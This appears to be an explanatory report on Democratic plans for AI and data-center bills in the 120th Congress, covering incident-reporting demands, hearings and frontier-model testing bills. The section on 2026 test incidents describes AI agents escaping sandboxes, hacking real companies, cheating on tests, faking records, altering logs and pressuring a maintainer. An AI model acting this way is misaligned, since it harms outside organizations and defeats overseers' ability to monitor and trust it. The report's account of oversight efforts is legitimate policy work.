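# Democratic plans for AI and data-center legislation in the 120th US Congress

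## What Democrats announced after the November 2026 election

Democrats won both the US House and Senate on 3 November 2026. President Donald Trump, a Republican, stays in office until January 2029. Within three days of the vote, Democratic lawmakers, their aides and outside advocates were describing a series of bills on artificial intelligence (AI) and on data centers, the large facilities where companies train and run AI systems. Democrats plan to introduce these bills in the 120th Congress, which convenes in January 2027 and sits for two years. The outgoing 119th Congress, under Republican control, passed very little such legislation.

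### The result and the calendar

As of 4 December 2026, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats and Republicans 173 (Lee, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*, 2026). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs in December (ABC News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262. They will also have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting independents such as Bernie Sanders who caucus with them. Republicans held nine of those seats before the election (Rosenberg, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises 'Economic Populism'*, 2026).

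These figures are based on the Associated Press's calls of individual races; the states certify the results. Counts from early November are lower because close races were still undecided. On 10 November, the law firm K&L Gates reported majorities of "at least" 250 seats in the House and 54 in the Senate, in *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

Democrats do not all agree on AI and data centers, but House leaders could lose 42 of their own members and still pass a bill without Republican help, since a bill needs 218 votes when every member is present. The political scientist Michele Swers told Lee that small factions can "wield a lot of influence" when majorities are narrow, but a dozen Democrats sympathetic to the AI industry could not stop a bill in this House by themselves. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where the Democrats' 56 seats fall short of the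 60 votes that most bills need. Democrats do not have the two-thirds majority in either chamber that they would need to override a presidential veto.

Control of Congress changes at noon on 3 January 2027, when the new members' terms begin. The full House then elects its speaker. Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries of New York for the post on 18 November (PBS News, *Democrats nominate Hakeem Jeffries to become House speaker, a historic first*, 2026). Senate Democrats chose Chuck Schumer, also of New York, as majority leader on 1 December, by a reported 38 votes to 12 over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland.

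Any bill not enacted by the end of the 119th Congress dies, however far it has advanced. Its sponsor can reintroduce it in the 120th, but it gets a new number and goes back to committee, and the sponsor has to gather cosponsors again. Sponsors often revise the text before reintroducing a bill, so a 2026 bill is good evidence of what its sponsor wanted that year but somewhat weaker evidence of what the sponsor will file in 2027.

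### Three kinds of bill

The main early account of the plans is a Reuters report of 6 November 2026 by Courtney Rozen, which ran in Claims Journal as *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*. Rozen's sources described bills on electricity costs, the testing of AI models, and the legal liability of AI companies.

The electricity bills would shield consumers from price rises that come with data centers. These facilities use so much power that utilities build new plants and lines to serve them, and a utility can spread the cost over all its customers, including households. At an event in Washington on 5 November, Schumer said that protecting consumers from these costs would be among his priorities for the next year. His statement carries some weight because the majority leader largely decides which bills reach the Senate floor, but he did not name a bill. Of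 the party's AI-related plans, this one fits most easily into the rest of its program. After his election as leader, Schumer said that voters wanted "an agenda of economic populism", and ABC News reported that the Democrats' agenda for their first 100 days is about the cost of living, with swift votes planned on Medicaid cuts and health-insurance tax credits. A bill about testing AI models would have to compete with these cost-of-living measures for time.

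Lori Trahan, a House Democrat from Massachusetts, plans to push legislation under which independent experts would evaluate leading AI models against safety standards, according to Francis Grubar, her deputy chief of staff. Rozen called Trahan one of the party's leading voices on AI policy.

The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so drafters define frontier models by the computing power used to train the model, the money the developer spent, or the developer's revenue. The measure can differ from bill to bill, and it determines which companies a bill covers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, already evaluates such models for the federal government. The Biden administration founded it as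 the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

Grubar said that Trahan will also pursue legislation clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their AI systems act in harmful ways. The legislation could greatly change companies' liability, depending on its text.

On two of the three subjects, the only source named in the Reuters report is the office of one House member, Trahan. Trahan's plans are the most specific in the report, but an aide's account of what a member intends does not commit the party.

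The other Democrats whom Rozen quoted or described were further from legislation:

- Zoe Lofgren of California, who is seeking to chair the House Science Committee, said Democrats would work on "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". The phrase comes from a statement of 4 November, House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026), in which AI gets one sentence beside quantum computing and fusion energy. Lofgren's "first and foremost" pledge there was to end what the statement calls Trump's politicization of science.
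- Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that Congress should call AI executives to testify under oath. This is a demand for hearings, which need no new law.
- Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, called during the campaign for an independent agency with the power to police AI developers. No other Democrat in the report took up the idea.

### Priorities, drafts and bills

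Much of the coverage in November failed to distinguish stated priorities from frameworks, which are closer to legislation. A stated priority, such as Schumer's on electricity, commits a politician to a subject but leaves the remedy open. A framework also sets out principles. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published one on 7 October 2026, with six principles for legislation and executive action on what the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) calls "catastrophic risks and other AI harms". The framework gives the federal government a role in testing, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported, but principles contain no legal definitions or penalties for anyone to dispute.

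A discussion draft is bill text that a member publishes for comment before formally introducing it, so that companies, advocates and other offices can go through it line by line. An introduced bill has a number, a sponsor and a committee to consider it. The 120th Congress had not yet met in November 2026, so none of the plans had been introduced in it, even if their sponsors already had text from the 119th.

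### What the outgoing Congress did

Rozen described the plans as a sharp shift. Rozen said lawmakers in the Republican-led Congress had mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass bills restricting it, while voters turned against the rapid building of data centers.

In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove such images on request. The act covers what people do with the output of AI systems and doesn't require developers of frontier models to test them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to keep states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress therefore neither wrote general federal rules for AI developers nor stopped the states from writing theirs. This had not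 changed a month before the election, judging by The Daily Chronicle's *Cantwell unveils AI safety framework as Congress stalls ahead of election* (2026).

Most federal action on AI in these two years came from the White House. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) lists a July 2025 action plan that promoted faster permits and fewer regulatory obstacles, and a September 2026 accord in which leading companies promised safeguards and external audits. The accord relies on the companies' own commitments and creates no regulator. Franzen also doubts that the election gave Democrats a single mandate on AI, since the party's new senators won in states as different as Maine, Kansas and Texas.

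### Who will control the committees

Almost every bill goes first to a committee, and most bills never leave it. The chair decides which bills get a hearing and which get a markup, where members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair also directs most of the committee's staff and largely chooses the witnesses. Some chairs can issue subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, largely on their own. The chair of the House Oversight Committee only has to consult the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, as K&L Gates explained. Parties usually divide committee seats roughly in proportion to their strength in the whole House, so Democrats can expect comfortable majorities on committees too.

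The new majority's committee powers do not depend on the president. The Democrats and advocates who spoke to Rozen admitted few doubts about their bills' prospects, but they also wanted to use the committees to compel testimony from industry leaders and to build support for action in case AI systems cause serious harm. Four committees matter most for the plans on AI and electricity.

| Committee | Why it matters here | Likely chair | Basis for expecting this |
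|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | AI policy; the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI | Maria Cantwell, Washington | Ranking member in the 119th Congress |
| House Science | Federal research and technical standards, including CAISI's parent agency | Zoe Lofgren, California | Ranking member; declared a bid for the chair on 4 November |
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection, communications and electricity | Frank Pallone, New Jersey | Ranking member in the 119th Congress |
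| House Oversight | Investigations of government and of companies | Robert Garcia, California | Ranking member; K&L Gates expects Garcia to take the chair |

Trahan already sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which Democrats are preparing to take over, as Keith (2026) reported in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. Her seat gives her plans a practical advantage over El-Sayed's agency because a sponsor on the committee handling a bill can argue for it at every stage.

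The party settled its top leadership in the four weeks after the election, but its committee chairs were still expected rather than confirmed. Schumer's list of 3 December fills a dozen leadership posts and names no committee chairs (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). In the House, Jeffries announced on 2 December that Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida would again co-chair the Steering and Policy Committee, the party body that recommends most committee chairs to the full caucus (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026).

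House Democrats may also change their rules for choosing committee leaders. A party panel under Mike Levin of California was due to review term limits for those leaders on 4 December, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Inch Closer to Committee Term Limits* (2026). Pallone would be most exposed to a limit, having been the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce since 2015, while Lofgren has held that position on Science only since 2023. The effect would depend largely on whether the limit counted years already served and years in the minority.

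Senate Democrats were debating how to set up AI guardrails quickly, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). A select committee is a panel that a chamber creates for a single subject. Some can only investigate and report, while others can write bills. If the AI committee could write bills, it would take over jurisdiction that now belongs largely to Cantwell's committee.

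### The fall in technology shares

The prospect of new rules worried investors, though it is hard to tell how much. Technology shares fell steeply on Thursday 5 November, two days after the vote, and continued to fall in Europe and Asia on Friday. Rozen attributed the fall to concern that the new Congress would slow AI development and to fear that the industry's enormous spending on construction would not bring in enough revenue. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, mentioned only the concern about regulation and described the fall as the largest one-day loss in the history of the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index.

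Wilkins gave no figure and did not say whether the record was in points or in percent. After years of gains, an index can lose a record number of points in a fall that is smaller in percentage terms than earlier ones. The Nasdaq lost about 12 percent on a single day in March 2020. The timing also does not single out the election as the cause. Democrats were publicly known to have taken both chambers by Wednesday morning, a full day before the fall, although Schumer did make his remarks about data centers on Thursday.

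## The demand for incident reports within 48 hours, and the hearings planned for 2027

Some House Democrats want Congress to find out what AI companies know about their systems before it decides on AI rules. They cite a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI models broke into real computer systems during tests. The companies largely decided what the public learned about these incidents and when. While in the minority, Democrats could only request more information by letter, as they did from August to October, but from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to demand it.

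### What happened in the tests

Developers measure how well a model can hack by giving it exercises in a sandbox, a computing environment that should be closed off from the outside world. The models usually work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and little human direction. In several tests in 2026, agents reached the internet and attacked organizations that had not agreed to take part.

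The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and tools. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder, which it suspected was an autonomous AI agent, had broken into the systems that run its service. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was one it had been testing. According to a letter from House Democrats published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), both companies said the agent broke in to cheat on the test by finding its answers. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the test.

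MeriTalk called this the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI, but days later, on 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had each broken into a real organization's systems, the earliest in April. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a contractor that ran the tests, had left the test environment connected. Anthropic first classed the incidents as operational failures rather than alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that the internet they had reached was a simulation. But in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, Anthropic also covered a fourth case and judged the behavior misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

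The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported similar incidents on 4 August. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts and services. Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models in August, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). A case involving Google's Gemini followed in September and affected three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

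OpenAI and Anthropic had removed or weakened safeguards that apply to ordinary users, so their incidents are poor evidence of how often a public product would do the same. They better show whether developers can contain and monitor the systems they test. Anthropic did not notice its first three break-ins for months, and the attack on Hugging Face seems to have begun several days before OpenAI knew of it.

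### The August letters

The first request to OpenAI came from both parties. Andy Ogles of Tennessee, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its Democratic ranking member, asked for a briefing on how the models got around their safeguards and why nobody had spotted the activity sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Their letter of 31 July, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), was cooperative. They said they looked forward to working with industry and noted that guardrails on AI models can also hinder people defending a network.

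Democrats took a harder line ten days later. On 10 August, Doris Matsui of California and Greg Casar led 29 House Democrats in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Twenty-two of the same members also signed a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The figure of 51 signers counts these 22 people twice. The signers wanted both companies to release the incident logs publicly and to answer questions (23 for OpenAI and 17 for Anthropic) by 24 August.

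Members asked when the agent started trying to get past security, when the company found out and whom it told, and how often in the past year a model the company used internally had gone outside its authorized limits. They also asked each company which of its internal systems a model could use to influence the training or safety testing of later models.

Two questions examined the companies' reasoning more closely. One concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The members wrote that in February 2026 OpenAI had released a model it rated high-risk for cybersecurity without certain safeguards against misalignment, on the grounds that the model could not act on its own for long periods. OpenAI had no robust test for that ability at the time. The members asked how OpenAI would comply with its framework after the Hugging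 Face incident.

The other question was for Anthropic, which had first concluded that its models sincerely believed the internet was a simulation. That conclusion seemed to depend on what the models wrote while reasoning through the task. The members quoted Anthropic's own research, which had found that such written reasoning often leaves out what actually drives a model's behavior (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked whether the company had checked the stated belief in any other way, such as by examining the model's internal workings or rerunning the test under changed conditions. Anthropic's reversal in September suggests that this was a good question, although the letter may not have caused it.

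Also on 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members in all, asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. They wanted the executives to explain under oath what had caused the incidents and whether the companies had been negligent. They wanted independent experts to testify too, and the hearings to establish which regulation would prevent a repeat. The members also asked that the hearings cover the prospect of AI displacing millions of workers, which would make the inquiry much broader than one into failed security tests.

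Bernie Sanders wrote separately to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg on the same day, telling them to pause development, according to The Next Web. Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut sought OpenAI's records after *The New York Times* published new details of the breach, according to his office's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*. The advocacy group Public Citizen called for an immediate congressional investigation in *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*.

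### What the companies gave in reply

Both companies answered, but neither released its logs. OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It referred members to a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks.

Casar (2026) told Altman on 2 September that this was "insufficient" and complained that OpenAI had picked the investigators and given them six days of supervised access. The investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, did not see everything the models had produced, and could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

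The published reports showed a much larger attack than OpenAI had first described. By Casar's account, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated through a message board they had improvised on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some faked records of their actions or tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. Agents first got through OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the company let the tests continue both times.

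Casar's complaint about the scope of the investigation is fair, but most of the new information in his letter came from these voluntary reports. Outsiders learned more from a few days with some of the logs than from a list of 23 questions. This supports giving investigators access to records, which a committee can compel, more than it supports sending more letters.

Casar also said that OpenAI had not disclosed how many times its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet or whether it had told any government agency about the breach, and that it had neither confirmed nor denied a Reuters report of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. Anthropic had not said how often its models had gone outside their authorized limits in the past year. It had failed to answer most of the questions fully, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic,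 Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar gave both companies until 15 September to provide fuller answers.

### The 48-hour request

In late October the Democratic leaders on the House committees that handle AI wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX, asking them to report "misalignment and safety incidents" to Congress within 48 hours. This would give Congress more regular information than answers about past incidents. Frank Pallone of Energy and Commerce and Zoe Lofgren of Science announced the request in news releases that Targeted News Service carried on 29 October. Pallone and Lofgren are the likely chairs of those committees in 2027, so their letter carries more weight than Casar's, most of whose signers lead no committee.

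The committee leaders wanted the companies to detail their security practices and to report cases in which AI tools took actions that their designers did not intend, according to Rozen's report in Claims Journal. The second request uses a common description of a misalignment incident, but it is very broad as a trigger for reports. It would cover an agent that deletes the wrong file as well as one that breaks into another company. A large developer runs thousands of agents and could have many minor cases to report every day. Casar's August letters contain a narrower list that would be easier to apply: using a system or credential without permission, evading or disabling monitoring, and a model changing its own permissions.

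The 48-hour deadline also needs a defined starting point. If the 48 hours run from the event, Anthropic would have missed the deadline for its April break-in by months, without knowing there was anything to report. If they run from discovery, the company could have complied in July, but the rule would not have sped up the discovery, and a developer that monitored its tests poorly would have less to report than one that monitored them well. The questions on security practices may therefore matter as much as the deadline.

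Two days is short compared with other proposals and laws. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027, and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). As introduced in the outgoing Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give companies seven days from discovery to notify the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress of the most serious threats, according to PYMNTS. News of a grave incident could therefore take nine days to reach Congress. However, Moran's bill would make reporting a legal duty, while the committee leaders' deadline depends on the companies' consent.

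The obvious objection to a 48-hour rule is that early reports are often wrong. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's first account left out most of the scale of the attack, and Anthropic took more than a month to reach its final view of why its models behaved as they did. A company with two days to report would send lawmakers guesses, probably after its lawyers had removed anything useful. Its engineers would also be writing to Congress when they most needed to be containing the problem.

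A workable solution to this, already used in cybersecurity law, is to require less information at first. Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, companies in critical sectors send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of the notification. In the early warning, they only have to report that something has happened and whether it may be malicious or may spread across borders. A first notice to Congress could contain equally little. It is less clear why Congress should receive it first. A congressional committee cannot patch software or warn the other firms at risk, whereas the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency routinely coordinates such warnings.

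### Dismissed researchers and a paused model

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats also wrote to Altman about people inside OpenAI who might have warned of the problem. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly after it checked their personal phones and found that their chats with a researcher at Redwood used disappearing messages. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The researchers said they had never given confidential information to anyone outside the company. The members asked what the three had shared and why it was grounds for dismissal, and wanted OpenAI to promise not to dismiss employees for sharing safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

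The members had reason to worry about employees' silence. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Casar had asked OpenAI about such warnings, but its August reply did not mention them.

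The members said OpenAI had since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. They asked it to keep the pause until independent oversight was in place, and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. No federal body has the power to provide such oversight, so OpenAI would in effect be waiting for Congress to legislate. On the day of the letter, OpenAI reported that its new monitoring system, run on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. That is encouraging, but the system was built after the breach, so its engineers already knew what it had to catch.

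### What changes when Democrats hold the gavels

No one was legally required to answer these letters. An individual member of Congress has no legal power to make a private company reply, and a ranking member has little. In August, The Next Web reported that the letters had so far led to no hearings, subpoenas or rules.

The majority party on a committee can subpoena more than chief executives. It could subpoena the dismissed researchers and Irregular, which ran tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic and did not detect the Anthropic break-ins. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so someone who is afraid to volunteer information may prefer to be subpoenaed. Witnesses can still invoke their Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate themselves, but corporations have no such right and must hand over subpoenaed documents.

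The oath adds less than Casar's demand for it suggests, because lying to Congress in a committee investigation is already a crime, even for an unsworn witness. The greater change is that the committee can ask for records to check the answers against.

If someone defies a subpoena, the full chamber can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the US attorney for the District of Columbia. A conviction carries a jail sentence of up to a year. The US attorney works for the Justice Department, which decides for itself whether to prosecute. It charged Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, in 2021, when Democrats held both the House and the White House. In 2024 it declined to prosecute Attorney General Merrick Garland after a Republican House held him in contempt. A Democratic Congress in 2027 would send its referrals to Trump's Justice Department.

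The alternative, asking a court to enforce the subpoena, takes time. The closest precedent for an AI company is probably Backpage, a classified-advertising website that a Senate subcommittee investigated over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed the website's chief executive in October 2015, the Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. The House took more than two years, from April 2019 to June 2021, to get testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, but the White House had resisted that subpoena on grounds that a private company could not use. Delay still favors the company, because House subpoenas lapse when a Congress ends.

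Companies will also say that the material contains trade secrets. Committees can reject that as grounds for refusal, but in practice they tend to negotiate, and agree to redactions or let staff read documents in a closed room. Casar has asked for public release, which is harder to get. The logs, instructions and scoring rules he wants could reveal how OpenAI trains its models, and perhaps unfixed security holes. A committee could reasonably insist on seeing all of this and still have good reason not to publish it.

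### What Jensen Huang's testimony produced

A Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, while Republicans still controlled the chamber, gives some idea of what to expect when a chief executive testifies. Senators questioned Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the designer of most of the chips used to train AI models. They asked about chips reaching China despite US export controls, and about reports of a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset.

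Huang told senators he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In May 2025, he had said publicly there was no evidence of chips being diverted. The senators got a significant admission that Nvidia will find hard to take back when Congress next debates export controls.

The senators learned much less about whether Nvidia itself had done anything wrong. Huang said that the company had complied with the rules, and a Justice Department official said that it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senators would need shipping records and customer files to test such assurances.

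The same limit would apply to a hearing on AI incidents. Altman or Amodei could truthfully swear that his company has disclosed every break-in it knows of. Amodei could have sworn to that in June 2026, when Anthropic's server records contained three break-ins that the company had not detected.

### Which hearings to expect

Casar has made the clearest demand for hearings but cannot call one himself. He sits on the Oversight Committee, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), and would need its chair, probably Robert Garcia, to agree. Ramirez would be in a stronger position if she moved up from ranking member to chair of the cybersecurity subcommittee, where she has already worked with a Republican on this subject. In the Senate, Blumenthal has been the ranking member of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which investigated Backpage.

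Lofgren and Pallone can follow up their own 48-hour request, but their committees will also have other subjects to pursue. On 12 November Lofgren's staff told a long list of agencies, companies and individuals to preserve their records for future oversight. House Science Committee Democrats' *Letters* names NASA, the National Science Foundation, several climate researchers, the mining company USA Rare Earth and the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald among the recipients. Most of the committee Democrats' other letters in 2026 concerned the Trump administration's treatment of federal science. On 2 December they asked the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate the administration's conflicts of interest with Nvidia.

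Skeptics regard hearings with chief executives as theater. Members usually get about five minutes each, many use the time to make a speech, and a well-prepared witness can avoid answering until the time runs out. Altman already testified under oath in May 2023 and told a Senate subcommittee that he favored a licensing agency for the most capable models, but Congress did not create one.

This is a fair description of many hearings, but committee staff can first obtain documents and interview engineers in private for hours, so that members know which answers to challenge. Most of the questions in the August letters are better suited to that work than to a televised session, since no chief executive could recall every occasion on which a model left its sandbox. Internal documents were central to the October 2021 hearing at which Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified about what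 the company's research had found on Instagram and teenagers. The hearing led to years of work on a children's online safety bill, which passed the Senate in 2024 by 91 votes to 3 and then died in the House.

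## Bills that would require independent testing of advanced models

Three proposals from the last weeks of 2026 would have outsiders examine the most capable models, or the companies that build them, early enough to stop a release. They are Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. The sponsors disagree about who should do the evaluating, how far the federal government should set the safety standard, and whether a company should need permission to release a model.

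The texts are still changing. Trahan published a summary of the revision on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline the same day and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The 119th Congress ends a month after that, so the bill will need to be reintroduced in January.

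### The sponsors' case for outside checks

"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She argued that developers write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use.

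Schiff (2026), a California Democrat, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that lawmakers had left technology companies to regulate themselves on social media and on foreign interference online, and had failed both times. Schiff thought placing independent monitors inside AI companies was promising and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. A voluntary scheme puts a careful developer at a disadvantage because a rival can release a product during the weeks the developer spends with outside monitors.

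Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups, among them Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, had made a similar request in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They asked for mandatory independent audits and binding government safety standards, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act largely provides for the audits without the binding standards.

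The summer's incidents showed that developers can lose track of their own models for weeks or months, which supports the argument for outside monitoring. They are weaker evidence for checks just before release, because the break-ins happened during testing. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities will also lead to more exercises of the kind that went wrong, unless it covers how companies run them.

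### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much longer text, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft ran to 269 pages, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the two texts. The table of contents in *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), from Trahan's office, shows that its later sections covered subjects far from model testing, such as liquid cooling and research security. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

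The draft's section on frontier models won praise from people who disliked other parts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill on 23 July. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

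In those seven weeks the sponsors also changed how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the June draft, if a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a judge to block it, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the draft. The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model by order, which the company can challenge afterwards. This is faster, and it moves the first decision from a judge to a cabinet member.

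The sponsors also replaced CAISI, to which verifiers would have reported under the June draft, with a new regulator. The July bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, license the verifiers and receive incident reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official. The Senate confirms most under secretaries, but under this wording a Democratic Senate would have no vote on the appointment.

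The July bill also changes which developers are covered. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an earlier post by the same blogger, points out that this would have exempted a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, from every duty. The July bill drops the revenue condition for its basic duties, so such a laboratory would at least have to report serious incidents. It would still be exempt from the audits, because the higher tiers keep a revenue test.

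The July bill defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than the June draft by requiring that the deaths or damage come from a "single incident". The harm from a model that helped thousands of people commit small frauds would therefore not meet the definition, whatever the total loss. But the July bill expands the list of reportable incidents to include deception. A company would have to report a model that deceived it to get around its controls, if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke deception.

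### What the July text requires

The figures here come from the July bill, the fullest version of the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan's November revision may change them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take roughly a month to perform that many operations. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

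Duties increase with company size. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Trahan's office describes three tiers, and each carries the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who falls into it (July 2026 bill) | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report critical safety incidents |
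| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier with access to its records at any time |

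The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so Google and Meta easily fall into the top tier. The Under Secretary can raise the thresholds by regulation but cannot lower them. This is odd because the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms and hardware, and better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous model fell below 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could extend the law to it.

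The annual audit checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The company chooses its risk thresholds, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The verifier, an independent verification organization, has the harder job of judging whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

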